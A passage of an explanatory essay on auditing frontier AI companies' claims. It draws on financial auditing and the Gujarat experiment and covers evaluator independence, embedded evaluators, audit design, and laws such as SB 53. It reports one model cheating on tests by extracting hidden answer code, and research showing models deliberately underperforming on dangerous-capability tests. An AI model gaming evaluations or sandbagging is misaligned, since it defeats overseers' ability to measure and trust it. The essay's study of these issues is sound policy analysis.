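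Large accounting firms should therefore be harder to corrupt. Duflo and colleagues agreed that a market with a few big firms gives auditors better incentives, and they found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Auditors of listed companies also risk lawsuits from investors.

This argument fails when the partner running an audit has different incentives from the firm, as happened at Andersen. Enron's fees were about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose than to gain from a lax audit. But the partner who ran the Enron account had built his career on that client, and losing it would have hurt him much more than it hurt the firm. A jury later convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm had almost closed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005.

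Companies also have legitimate reasons to choose their own auditors. An auditor may need months to understand a billing system that charges for trillions of tokens, and a lottery could assign one who has never seen such a system. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, so that they wouldn't have to learn a new client's books every year.

Having state employees do the audits could be worse. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because it thought the state's own inspections had failed. The experiment kept the private auditors and changed only their incentives, so it is not evidence for replacing them with officials.

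### Who checks the auditors

After Enron, Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must now do the hiring, and the auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client. Three former SEC chairmen argued for making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a sample of each large audit firm's audits every year. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that the inspectors review the auditor's work instead of auditing the company again. They record a serious deficiency, called a Part I.A finding, when they believe the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

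For the four largest firms, Thomson Reuters gives deficiency rates of 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. The rate fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections, published in August 2026. Flook (2026) reported 5% for Deloitte and for EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, compared with 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. The gap fits the argument that the biggest firms protect their reputations, but they also have more money to spend on training and technology, which could also explain it.

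The fault rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025.

The rates don't describe all audits, because inspectors choose many of their cases for being risky. The samples are also small. PwC's 9% came from six deficient audits out of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The PCAOB warns in its *2026 Inspection Procedures* that it doesn't try to find every deficiency even in the audits it reviews. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, also cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the results as a full assessment of a firm.

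An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), questioned whether the latest improvement was real. The four firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, but would have been between 14% and 17% if they had continued their recent progress. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years. The essay put the odds that chance alone explained the combined fall at 1 in 14,000.

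The alternative explanation is political. The Trump administration's SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and one large law firm told them there had never been a better time to challenge findings. The four reports were dated from 21 May to 22 July, while the previous year's all had the same date, so the board may have spent extra time on some firms' objections.

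The essay says this is speculation, since the process is confidential. The 8% rate is also less surprising when the trend starts in 2020, when the rate was 12%, rather than in 2022. But the PCAOB has not published a study explaining how the firms might have improved this much, though it did publish one explaining the smaller improvement a year earlier.

Fees on public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, an arrangement much like Gujarat's common pool. This stops an audit firm from withholding payment after a bad inspection, but it gives influence to whoever sets the budget. Canadian Accountant reported that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5% in a year.

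### How AI evaluators get their money

Bodies that test frontier models have tried several ways to stay independent. METR relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing tokens that the companies provide. It also receives support from Britain's AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026.

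Epoch AI also depends mainly on donors, although OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That donor's largest earlier gift was $8.5 million, in April 2025.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest, because a donor who owns shares in a company can gain or lose from what an evaluator publishes about it. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic funds support METR, also invested in that round. There is no sign that any of them has tried to influence a result.

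Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, generally charges for its evaluations. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve market rates, as in other industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove the reward for a favourable result on the current contract, but a company that dislikes the result can still give the next contract to someone else, which also worried auditors under Gujarat's old system.

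Commercial testers can have closer ties to the companies they rank. The business that runs Chatbot Arena began selling evaluations to AI companies in 2025. In June that year, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which publishes model rankings, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as AISI, so an AI company can't cut off the institutes' income. But governments want AI companies to invest in their countries. AISI is part of the British ministry that signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, partly to attract investment and bring AI into public services. A new government can also change an institute's purpose. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

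### Who grants access

METR charges AI companies no fee, but it still depends on them for special access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer. The other three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | US company audit | METR's work with AI companies |
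|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The factory | Researchers, by lottery | The company's audit committee | The AI company, if METR agrees |
| Who pays | The factory | A common pool | The company | Donors, with free tokens from AI companies |
| Who rechecks the work | Nobody regularly | College engineers | The PCAOB | Nobody regularly |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

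METR's arrangement differs from both of Gujarat's systems, so the experiment can't show how well it works. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, whom they would choose and pay themselves.

A company can also decide what an outsider examines. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it trained them further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, which would have taken too many resources. Such a review can find a badly designed test, but it is less likely to catch a false or missing record.

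There is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR published its finding that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR staff had also found weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. Anthropic later let METR review two sections of its next risk report and gave it the internal data for its October estimate. But this evidence comes from one company that wants a reputation for safety, and another company might stop cooperating after being criticised.

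### Who can stop publication

OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol model, a version without some safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning for a test in June 2026 (METR, 2026). In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its summary. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

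OpenAI did allow METR to publish an unflattering result. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR's estimate of the longest task the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

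METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So when METR's own test failed, the outside evaluation depended to some extent on the company's figures.

Readers can't tell from published reports how often companies block or delay unfavourable ones. Evaluators can at least describe what they removed from the reports they publish. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

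Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR (2026) tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They should avoid even saying that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because if they have seen unreleased models, the remark would reveal what they know. If a company published a misleading score, the outside evaluators with the best evidence against it might be unable to disclose that evidence.

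### Staff who change sides

Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build the models. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience helps evaluators ask better questions, but former employees may also have friends at the company or still own its shares.

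Some people leave because they disagree with their employer. Tom Cunningham, an economist now at METR, left OpenAI in 2025. Wired reported that he had told colleagues OpenAI's economic research was under pressure to serve as advocacy for the company.

Some people leave evaluation to work for AI companies or sell to them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That April, Tamay Besiroglu, who had confirmed OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company or sell to it may hesitate to embarrass it, even if it pays them nothing now.

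US accounting law addresses part of this problem with a waiting period. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or finance chief within a year, the audit firm can't audit that company. METR staff helped write AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators (METR, 2025).

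## What would an audit of a frontier model's claims need?

An audit of a model, like an audit of accounts, would have to start with a precise claim. Suppose a company advertises that its new model, Alder, completes 46% of software tasks that take an engineer two to four hours. Alder is invented, though OpenAI published a similar figure for its own research agents in November 2026. Nobody could confirm or reject the advertised figure without knowing which version of Alder the company tested, where the tasks came from and what counts as completing one.

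### From an advertisement to a testable claim

A better claim would be: "At its default settings, in one attempt and without human help, Alder 3.1 completes 46% of the coding tasks that business customers gave it in October 2026 and that would take an experienced engineer two to four hours." This rules out a special version of the model, a best-of-ten result, and tasks the company picked because Alder did well on them.

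The company and the auditor then need criteria for deciding whether a task belongs in the class and whether Alder succeeded. Two engineers might estimate each task's length separately, and a third could settle disagreements. Success might mean that the code passes tests Alder had no access to and that a reviewing engineer would accept it unchanged.

A coding agent's success rate can be much lower when a reviewer must approve its work. In 2025, METR gave 18 real programming tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of it was ready to use as it stood.

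The criteria should also cover how to count tasks that Alder refuses, runs out of time on or hands over to an older model. All of these should count as failures, since the claim is about Alder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of AI companies, argues that auditors should be able to set the measures themselves instead of only confirming the ones a company has chosen.

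### Which model, and how much access

The company can identify the version being audited by giving the auditor a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different one. The company should also supply hashes of the standing instructions, tools and safeguards shipped with the model. It has to supply all the hashes before the auditor picks the tasks, or it could train the model on them first.

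A matching hash shows that the company has the right file, but not that its servers ran it. An auditor can visit and watch engineers load the file, which makes it harder to swap in a different one, but the auditor still has to trust the company to some extent.

The auditor also needs enough access to test the claim. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor send prompts and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal calculations, or retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers training methods, data, documents and the company's own test results. They argue that black-box testing can miss serious faults because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and has few clues about where to look.

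*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

What an audit needs depends on the claim. To check the 46% figure, the auditor needs to query the right version of the model and see the full list of tasks and the record of every run. Reading the weights would add little. But if the company claimed that Alder can't help with a cyberattack, a thousand refusals would be weak evidence, because brief retraining might remove the refusals and leave the skill. The auditor would have to try that retraining, which requires white-box access.

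### Fixed settings and unseen tasks

Before the first run, the auditor and the company should write down the tools, token limit, prompts and number of attempts the test will use. If the claim is about what customers get, these should match the settings customers get. The auditor should also log every run, including crashes, so that the company can't repeat the test and report only the best result.

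If the company finished training Alder 3.1 and handed over its hash before 1 October, the model can't have learned the answers to October's tasks. The auditor would pick tasks at random from the full list and rerun each one on a copy of the customer's code as it was before Alder changed it.

A company could still remove embarrassing tasks from the list. But each task should have produced a usage charge, so the auditor can compare the list with the billing records. A financial audit would help the technical one here, because the financial auditor tests the same billing system.

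Real tasks have drawbacks too. Customers would have to let the auditor see their code, and those who agree may not be typical. Customers also choose which jobs to give a model, as OpenAI's researchers did, so the result would apply only to the work they delegate. An auditor could pay engineers to write new tasks instead, but those might be less like real work.

### How many tasks

The number of tasks to sample is:

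n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected success rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a rate of 46% and a margin of five percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 0.05² = 381.7, so the auditor needs about 382 tasks. If Alder completes 176 of them, the auditor can report a rate of 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 51%.

The size of the whole class makes little difference to the sample needed. A class of 5,000 tasks would still require a sample of about 355. But halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would take 1,527 tasks.

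The formula assumes that tasks are independent. If the auditor draws ten tasks from each customer, and tasks from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent tasks would. With a correlation of 0.1 between one customer's tasks, the auditor would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 725.

Running each task several times helps less than adding new tasks. Suppose four-fifths of the variation in results comes from some tasks being harder than others. Running every task five times would reduce the number of tasks needed only from 382 to 321, and would require 1,605 runs. If graders couldn't settle 20 of the 382 tasks, those tasks alone could move the result by 5.2 points, as much as the entire sampling margin.

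To reach a verdict from an estimate, the auditor also has to decide how large an error to tolerate. Suppose the two sides agree that a true rate below 41% would make the claim materially wrong, and the auditor will approve the claim only if 95% confident that the true rate is at least 41%. Alder must then complete at least 173 of the 382 tasks. Even with a true rate of exactly 46%, it would miss that target by chance more than a third of the time. Reducing this risk to 20% would take about 600 tasks.

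### An opinion that expires

The signed opinion might read: "We tested Alder 3.1, identified by the attached hash, on 600 tasks drawn at random from the class described. It completed 46%, and we found no material error in the company's claim." The auditor should also state what access the company refused and who paid for the audit.

The auditor should also specify when the opinion expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. The opinion on Alder would expire when the company changed the weights, default settings, tools or safeguards. It should also have a time limit, perhaps six months, because customers will start giving Alder different work.

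### Assurance levels and standards

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this level the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier models. AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

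At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. The Alder audit would belong near the bottom of the scale, because the auditor checks the task list against billing records but trusts the company's servers.

Their proposal is about safety and security, not sales claims, and they warn against judging a company by one part of its work. An auditor could confirm Alder's 46% without learning whether the company lets Alder run unsupervised on its own network. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, and those organisations would gain business or influence if companies adopted the plan. But the plan calls for a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms.

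Existing standards mostly concern the conditions under which evaluators work. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

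Government AI institutes are working on the methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The guidance aims to build internationally recognised approaches. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members to decide when one is needed.

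### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. An embedded evaluator can see unreleased models and abandoned tests, which the Alder audit would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

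On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' unedited reasoning.

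OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no fee and controls the rest of its report, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Even so, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

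In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised on 12 September. He also thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

An embedded team may discover a problem that nobody thought to ask about, but unlike an audit, its work doesn't test a fixed claim against set criteria, so readers can't tell how much to infer when it reports nothing on a subject. A team that spends months among a company's staff may also grow sympathetic to them. For these reasons, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for companies to host several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company.

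The two approaches can also be combined. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot follows this plan with four claims, one of which is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use.

### Proof from secure hardware

An auditor who can't be sure which model a company's servers are running could use a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. The audit would work like this:

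1. The company publishes a hash of Alder's weights, and the auditor publishes hashes of the testing program and the encrypted tasks.
2. The processor loads the program and calculates its hash. It signs that hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
3. The company and the auditor check the signature and hash. Each then sends the processor a key, one to decrypt the weights and one to decrypt the tasks.
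4. The program checks the weights against the published hash, runs the tasks and calculates the score.
5. The processor signs a statement that links the score to all the hashes, and anyone can check it with the manufacturer's public key.

An audit can keep the test tasks hidden from the company and the model's weights hidden from the auditor. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks this way on Meta's Llama 3.1.

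Running a language model in the secure mode of an NVIDIA H100 chip slows it down only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models with long inputs. For a coding agent, the tools it uses and the code it edits would also have to run inside the protected area, or the company could tamper with them.

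The method depends on the chip's signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors and could forge the statements that an auditor would rely on. They could also make an Nvidia chip appear to run in secure mode when it didn't. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company under audit or its cloud partner has because it owns the building. An auditor would therefore want cameras, seals or a server in a neutral place.

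### Proof from mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it requires no trust in a chip. It works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it.

Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company says that A × B = C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

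For an audit, the company would first publish a hash-like commitment to Alder's weights. It would then turn the model's calculations into a long series of equations, run a task and produce a proof that weights matching the commitment produce the given answer from the given prompt. The proof uses random checks on disguised versions of the numbers, so the auditor can confirm that the equations hold without seeing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine such proofs into a certificate of a model's score on a whole test set.

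The difficulty is the time it takes to generate a proof. *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, reports generating one in under 15 minutes for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens of text. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The same pass without a proof should take about half a second on a similar chip, so proving it was roughly 2,000 times slower.

As a rough estimate for Alder, proving all 382 tasks at zkLLM's speed would take about 47,000 chip-hours for a 13-billion-parameter model, if each task involves a million tokens. A model that uses 450 billion parameters at a time would need about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $3.2 million at $2 an hour. The true cost would be higher because long texts require extra calculations. Nobody has demonstrated the method at this scale.

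The auditor could cut the cost by asking for proofs of only a few runs, chosen at random after the company has committed to all the results. To raise a true success rate of 41% to 46%, the company would have to fake about 19 of its 176 claimed successes. Checking 27 of those 176 at random would have a more than 95% chance of exposing at least one fake, at 7% of the cost of proving every run.

Both methods would stop a company from testing one model and attributing the score to another. But unless the auditor counts the runs, a company could still run the test ten times and publish only the best signed score. The methods also don't show that the test was a good one.

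A cryptographic proof of a test score can be valid even if the score is misleading. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% between March and June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

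### Is the model on sale the model that passed?

An auditor's opinion on Alder 3.1 is of little use to customers if the company later cuts costs by storing the model's weights less precisely or sending some requests to a smaller model.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, describes a way to test from outside whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts many times to both and compares the answers. Individual answers can differ by chance, but the overall mix of wordings should match if the models are the same. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77% of the changes the researchers tried. Of 31 commercial services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave a different mix of answers from Meta's published weights.

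Those researchers could download the original weights, but nobody outside the company could download Alder's. The auditor would therefore have to collect several thousand reference answers during the audit and keep the prompts secret. Later tests should come from ordinary customer accounts, so the company can't recognise them and send them to the better model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai, Shi and colleagues, found that this kind of test, which compares answers, works poorly when a provider makes only small changes or swaps the model for only some requests. A difference in answers also doesn't show that the product is worse. To find that out, the auditor would have to run a new set of tasks. With another 382 tasks, the auditor would detect a fall in the score from 46% to 36% about four times in five.

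A company can also serve the wrong thing by accident. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, and Anthropic later admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline in quality users were reporting. Regular checks on the product would protect customers against mistakes as well as deliberate substitution.

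### Objections

The hardest objection to answer is that measurement isn't ready. NIST, the US standards agency, decided to keep detailed instructions out of its proposed standard for AI testing because the methods are still changing so quickly. Benchmarks other than FrontierMath also contain errors. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once the most popular benchmark, are faulty. An auditor's signed opinion might give a score from such a test more authority than it deserves.

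But an audit of a narrow claim doesn't require a mature science of intelligence. The 46% is a proportion of defined tasks, and statisticians have long known how to estimate proportions. The objection is much more serious for claims such as "safe" or "as good as a junior engineer", which have no agreed criteria. Auditors should decline to give an opinion on those claims until someone defines the terms.

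An audit also has to be fast because companies replace their models so often, but an auditor could reuse most of the work. Once engineers have classified and timed a large set of tasks, the auditor can draw a new random sample for each version of a model and rerun the test in days. The auditor would have to keep the tasks secret and regularly replace some of them.

Companies also worry about trade secrets and theft. Each outsider with access to the weights is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI company could let a few people read documents on its premises without taking anything away. This reply is convincing for documents but less so for weights, because a thief who copied the weights would have the entire product.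 Auditors can check most performance claims without access to the weights.

Cost is the weakest objection a large company could raise to an audit. Paying engineers $150 an hour to do all 382 tasks themselves, at an average of three hours each, would cost about $172,000. If grading, computing and the auditor's staff brought the total to $1 million, that would be about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A small company might find the same bill prohibitive. For companies of any size, the shortage of people who can do the work may limit audits more than money does.

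### When a measure becomes a limit

Auditors normally look for exaggeration, but a company may want to understate a figure that triggers obligations. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a measure of this kind.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies base shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They would agree on perplexity limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He published OpenAI's scores as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to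 2.1, where a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

Companies have so far had reason to advertise a low loss because it suggests a strong model, but under Pachocki's proposal, a company close to the limit would prefer a higher one. OpenAI measures its loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own private code, so each company would be evaluating its own model on a test that nobody else can see.

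The scores also can't be compared between companies. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, each with a total loss of 270. One model divides the text into 300 tokens and scores 0.90 per token, while the other divides it into 250 and scores 1.08. A rule that stops companies scoring below 1.0 would stop the first company but not the second. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the scores would still depend on which company's code was used.

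Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own trend. He objected to using loss as the only limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

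A company could exploit this gap by leaving much of the code out of pretraining, which would keep the model's loss on a code test high, and teaching it to program afterwards. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

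Test-takers who don't want a high score can deliberately do badly on most tests of ability. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do this on tests of dangerous knowledge when instructed to, while keeping their normal scores on other tests. A company that wanted to stay below a limit could train a model to do the same, so auditors have another reason to need white-box access when a low score benefits the company.

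According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, and common ways for companies to test models and check each other's safety claims. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. It also has an advantage over the amount of computing used in training, because it reflects improvements in efficiency.

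The proposal has no enforcement yet. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed it on 30 November but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Kaplan's reply did call for placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice of measure, since any limit would first restrict whichever of them was closer to it.

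An auditor could make the figure more reliable by writing new code after each model's training ended and measuring the model's loss per character on that code. The auditor would run these tests inside each company's own building. The auditor would also have to check that each company had declared all its models. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so records of chip and electricity use could reveal an undeclared model.

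## What do laws and agreements now require?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but as of December 2026 none requires companies to have their performance claims audited. The laws deal mainly with serious dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A company that exaggerates a coding score is more likely to break older laws against misleading customers and investors.

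A law or agreement could give an AI company four separate duties: to publish information, to be truthful, to let outsiders test its models, and to have an auditor examine its claims.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
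| Publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as SB 53 | A summary of training data | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to reduce risk | Nothing stated |
| Be truthful | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk | In information the regulator requests | Nothing beyond the Act | Nothing stated |
| Admit outside testers | No | No | If the European Commission demands it | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, an auditor or evaluator |
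| Be audited | No | No | No | No | Yes, but only safety controls |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | None stated |

### California and New York

SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers can publish a less detailed report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

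Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, though the law firm ZwillGen notes that an ordinary system card can serve as this report. Companies can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

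Under SB 53, a company's framework has to explain how it uses outside evaluators, and its report has to state how far they were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. An earlier draft would have required an independent audit every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. They also let companies give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

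SB 53 requires AI developers to be truthful only about certain subjects. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), developers can't make "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, and large developers can't make them about their frameworks either. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. An inflated score on an ordinary coding test would fall outside the law because it concerns neither subject. But if a company knew that its model could carry out major cyberattacks and told the public it couldn't, that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk as well as performance.

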